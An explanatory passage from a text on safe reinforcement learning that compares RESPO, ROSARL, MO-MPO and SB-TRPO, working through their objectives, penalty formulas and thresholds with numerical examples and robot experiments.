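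RESPO learns the answer from experience. Let φ(s) be the probability that the agent commits a violation at some point after starting in state s. It is 1 if s itself is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of φ over the possible next states:

$$\phi(s) = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is unsafe}],\ \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')]\big).$$

If a state leads to permanent safety with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state with φ = 0.5, its φ is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A neural network p(s) is trained to approximate φ for the safest policy. To guarantee convergence, the program multiplies the next state's value by a discount factor, so the network underestimates the risk of distant violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 100 steps from now gives p = 0.37 instead of 1.

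Let $V_r(s)$ and $V_c(s)$ be the expected discounted reward and cost from state s. The policy maximises the average over starting states of

$$(1-p(s))\,\big(V_r(s) - \lambda V_c(s)\big) - p(s)\,V_c(s).$$

Where p is 0, this is an ordinary Lagrangian objective with a threshold of zero. Where p is 1, the reward term disappears and the agent only minimises cost. The program also multiplies each increase in λ by 1 − p(s), so states from which violation is unavoidable hardly raise λ.

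An earlier method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), minimises the *largest* future violation once violation is unavoidable. An agent that has to incur a cost of 1 can then incur it again at every later step without worsening its objective. RESPO minimises the discounted total instead, so returning to safety improves the objective. Ganai and colleagues compared the two methods on a simple moving object that has to keep its position and velocity within limits. From states where the object could no longer avoid crossing a limit, RESPO brought it back to lasting safety, but RCRL didn't.

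RESPO's objective provably leads the agent back to the safe area whenever a way back exists, provided the environment is deterministic and the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the costs. Suppose staying outside the safe area costs 1 per step, and the only way back takes ten steps that cost 5 each. With γ = 0.99, returning costs about 48 and staying outside forever costs 100, so the agent returns. With γ = 0.9, returning costs about 33 and staying outside costs only 10, so it stays. The designer therefore still needs to know something about the relative sizes of the costs to choose γ.

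The experiments compared RESPO with seven other safety methods in six simulated environments. On HalfCheetah, RESPO had the highest reward and no violations. When the Point robot had to press buttons, RCRL had slightly more reward than RESPO but over three times as many violations. When a drone flew in circles, PPO-Lagrangian had more reward than RESPO and a cost near its threshold, while RESPO's cost was almost zero. When a car had to reach goals, RESPO's cost was not zero, and Ganai and colleagues describe it as within an acceptable range, so they still had to judge whether a positive cost was acceptable.

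They also ran PPO-Lagrangian with the threshold d set to 0. It had few violations but earned almost no reward, because λ grew quickly and the safety penalty outweighed the task reward. This is good evidence that estimating reachability does more than setting d to 0. But the estimate has to adapt more slowly than the policy and faster than λ. Making its learning rate ten times higher or lower roughly halved the reward, and a hundredfold change in either direction reduced it to almost nothing.

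The theory also needs a cap on λ that is high enough for any reduction in cost to outweigh any gain in reward. Ganai and colleagues derive the condition

$$\lambda_{\max} > \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T} H_\Delta P_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, T the length of an episode, $H_\Delta$ the smallest difference between two costs and $P_{\min}$ the smallest probability of reaching a sampled state. Even if $R_{\max}$, $H_\Delta$ and $P_{\min}$ are all 1, episodes of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99 require a cap of about 2.3 million, whereas Spoor and colleagues used 100. No practical cap is likely to satisfy the condition, and calculating it takes knowledge of both the reward and the cost scales.

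### A penalty derived from the reward

A fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour is hard to choose when the designer wants a particular level of cost. The choice is easier when the designer wants the lowest possible probability of harm, because any sufficiently large penalty works. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) estimates such a penalty during training, without a cost function or a threshold, for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state.

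An agent may prefer to fail if the penalty for failure is too small. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the episode ends. The goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that also ends the episode is one step away. Reaching the goal gives a return of −2 and entering the unsafe state gives −1, so the agent prefers the unsafe state. For the agent to prefer the goal, the reward for entering the unsafe state must be below −2.

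Nangue Tasse and colleagues generalise this to the *minmax penalty*,

$$\bar R = \min\left(R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right),$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards. D, the *diameter*, is the largest expected number of steps that any policy needs to finish, starting from the worst state. It counts only policies that are certain to finish. C, the *controllability*, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In the example, rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and C is 1, so the penalty is −2. With the same D and a C of 0.5, it would be −4. Taken literally, their definition makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so it works only if it compares policies that differ in safety.

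They prove that any reward below $\bar R$ in unsafe states makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of reaching those states. They also claim that any reward above $\bar R$ makes the optimal policy unsafe, but this isn't always true. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an exit with a reward of 1 and a pit with a reward of 0. The formula gives $\bar R = -1$, but the agent would still choose the exit if the pit's reward were −0.5. The formula therefore gives a penalty that is large enough, but not always the smallest that would work.

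Calculating D and C exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves. The practical algorithm instead records the lowest and highest rewards it has observed and the lowest and highest values its critic has predicted for any visited state. It sets the penalty to

$$\min(R_{\min},\ V_{\min} - V_{\max})$$

and uses this in place of the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. If predicted values have ranged from −3 to 5 and no reward has been below −8, the penalty is −8. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 5, the penalty grows by the same factor. The method has replaced the range of costs with the range of rewards, which the agent can measure as it learns.

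The penalty also feeds back into the values. Suppose the highest value is 5, and that from the worst state the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability q and otherwise earns nothing. The penalty settles at −5/(1 − q), which is −10 for q = 0.5 and −50 for q = 0.9. If q is 1, its magnitude grows without limit, like λ under an infeasible threshold. The recorded extremes never shrink, so a single large error by the critic can leave the penalty too high for the rest of training.

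Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested fixed penalties between −5 and 0 in a small grid with a lava square. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed convergence. The penalty the agent learned balanced safety and convergence speed well, and it was larger when the agent's movements were more random.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also modified a Safety Gym task so that any collision ended the episode. They compared TRPO with the learned penalty against ordinary TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, setting the threshold to 0 for the last two, which are constrained methods. Agents trained with the three baselines had high returns but collided in a relatively large share of episodes. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions, and the agent still completed the task, though with lower returns. With a cost of 1 per collision, an episode's total cost could never exceed 1, so a threshold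 of 1 or more would not have constrained the agent. They report that 0 was the best threshold they found.

The designer still has to identify the unsafe states, and the method applies only to those that end the episode. It can't limit how many seconds the workshop robot spends near people, because being near them doesn't end the episode. It also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest multiplying the penalty by different weights. Someone would then have to choose the weights, and the guarantee doesn't hold for weights below 1.

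### Influence instead of limits

Designers sometimes want to limit a quantity that isn't dangerous in itself, without knowing in advance how much of it a task requires. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot's actuator effort, the force or torque its motors exert. A designer wants to keep effort low to reduce wear, but can't easily work out beforehand how much the robot will need, which makes it hard to choose either a threshold or a penalty weight.

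In the MO-MPO method, the designer sets a number $\epsilon_k$ for each objective $k$, which limits how much that objective can change the policy in one update.

1. A separate critic $Q_k$ predicts the return for each objective. For effort, a higher return means less effort.
2. For each objective, the program calculates an improved set of action probabilities,

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right),$$

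and chooses $\eta_k$ so that the average KL divergence between $q_k$ and the current policy stays within $\epsilon_k$.

3. A single network learns to imitate all the $q_k$ at once, within a trust region.

If the designer measures effort in units a tenth the size, $Q_k$ becomes ten times as large. The program then sets $\eta_k$ ten times as large too, so $q_k$ doesn't change. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that learning worked over a wide range of $\epsilon_k$ values, and that their relative sizes determine the preference among objectives. An objective with $\epsilon_k = 0$ has no influence.

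Suppose a robot chooses between a vigorous movement, which is better for the task, and a gentle one, which takes less effort. It currently chooses each half the time. With ε = 0.02 for the task and 0.005 for effort, the task target is to move vigorously 60% of the time, and the effort target is to do so 45% of the time. The network that best fits both targets moves vigorously 52.5% of the time.

Repeating this update eventually makes the robot move vigorously about 99% of the time, whether that takes slightly more effort than moving gently or a thousand times as much. With two actions, the method uses only their ranking on each objective. In larger problems, the size of the differences between actions on an objective also matters, but no choice of $\epsilon_k$ sets a maximum level of effort. A designer whose motors overheat above a certain level of effort has to train the robot, measure its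 effort and adjust the settings if it is too high.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that, in a standard benchmark, MO-MPO found every policy that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another. It also outperformed weighted sums of the objectives on simulated and real robots. These results support using MO-MPO to explore trade-offs when the designer doesn't know the objectives' units well, but not as a substitute for a safety limit.

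### When some cost is acceptable

Zero is the wrong target for many costs. *SB-TRPO* accepts positive thresholds for resource consumption and wear, for example when a robot must finish its mission before its battery runs out. If energy use were the cost, SB-TRPO's exact updates would converge to the lowest possible consumption, which for most robots means standing still. The battery's capacity is a natural threshold, which the designer can read from a data sheet.

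Exposure, measured here as time near people, is similar. The workshop robot can avoid people by using the outside corridor, but it delivers 5 parts per run that way instead of 8. A firm that considers 20 seconds near people harmless has no reason to give up 3 parts per run to avoid it. If the corridor closes, a zero-cost requirement becomes infeasible, but a threshold of 20 seconds can still be met.

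Ganai and colleagues kept a positive threshold for one constraint in an experiment where two simulated drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. RESPO treated avoiding the walls and staying at least 0.5 metres apart as zero-cost constraints, with the walls taking priority. The constraint with the positive threshold was that the drones stay within 0.8 metres of each other so that they could communicate. Under RESPO, the drones avoided the walls throughout, but they were too far apart for part of the flight because one had to wait while the other went through. Requiring zero cost for communication as well would have conflicted with the task.

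The argument against positive thresholds is much stronger when the cost is a collision with a person. A benchmark's allowance of 25 unsafe steps has no justification in that case, and zero is a better training objective. But in a random environment even the safest policy may sometimes fail, and trained agents fail more often than that. SB-TRPO's agent completed 68% of its episodes on the Point goal task without a violation. Before deploying such an agent, someone has to decide what share of episodes must be free of violations, whether 68%, 99% or 99.999%. That decision sets a threshold on the rate of unsafe episodes, and the designer can base it on the harm each violation would cause without knowing what the algorithm can achieve.
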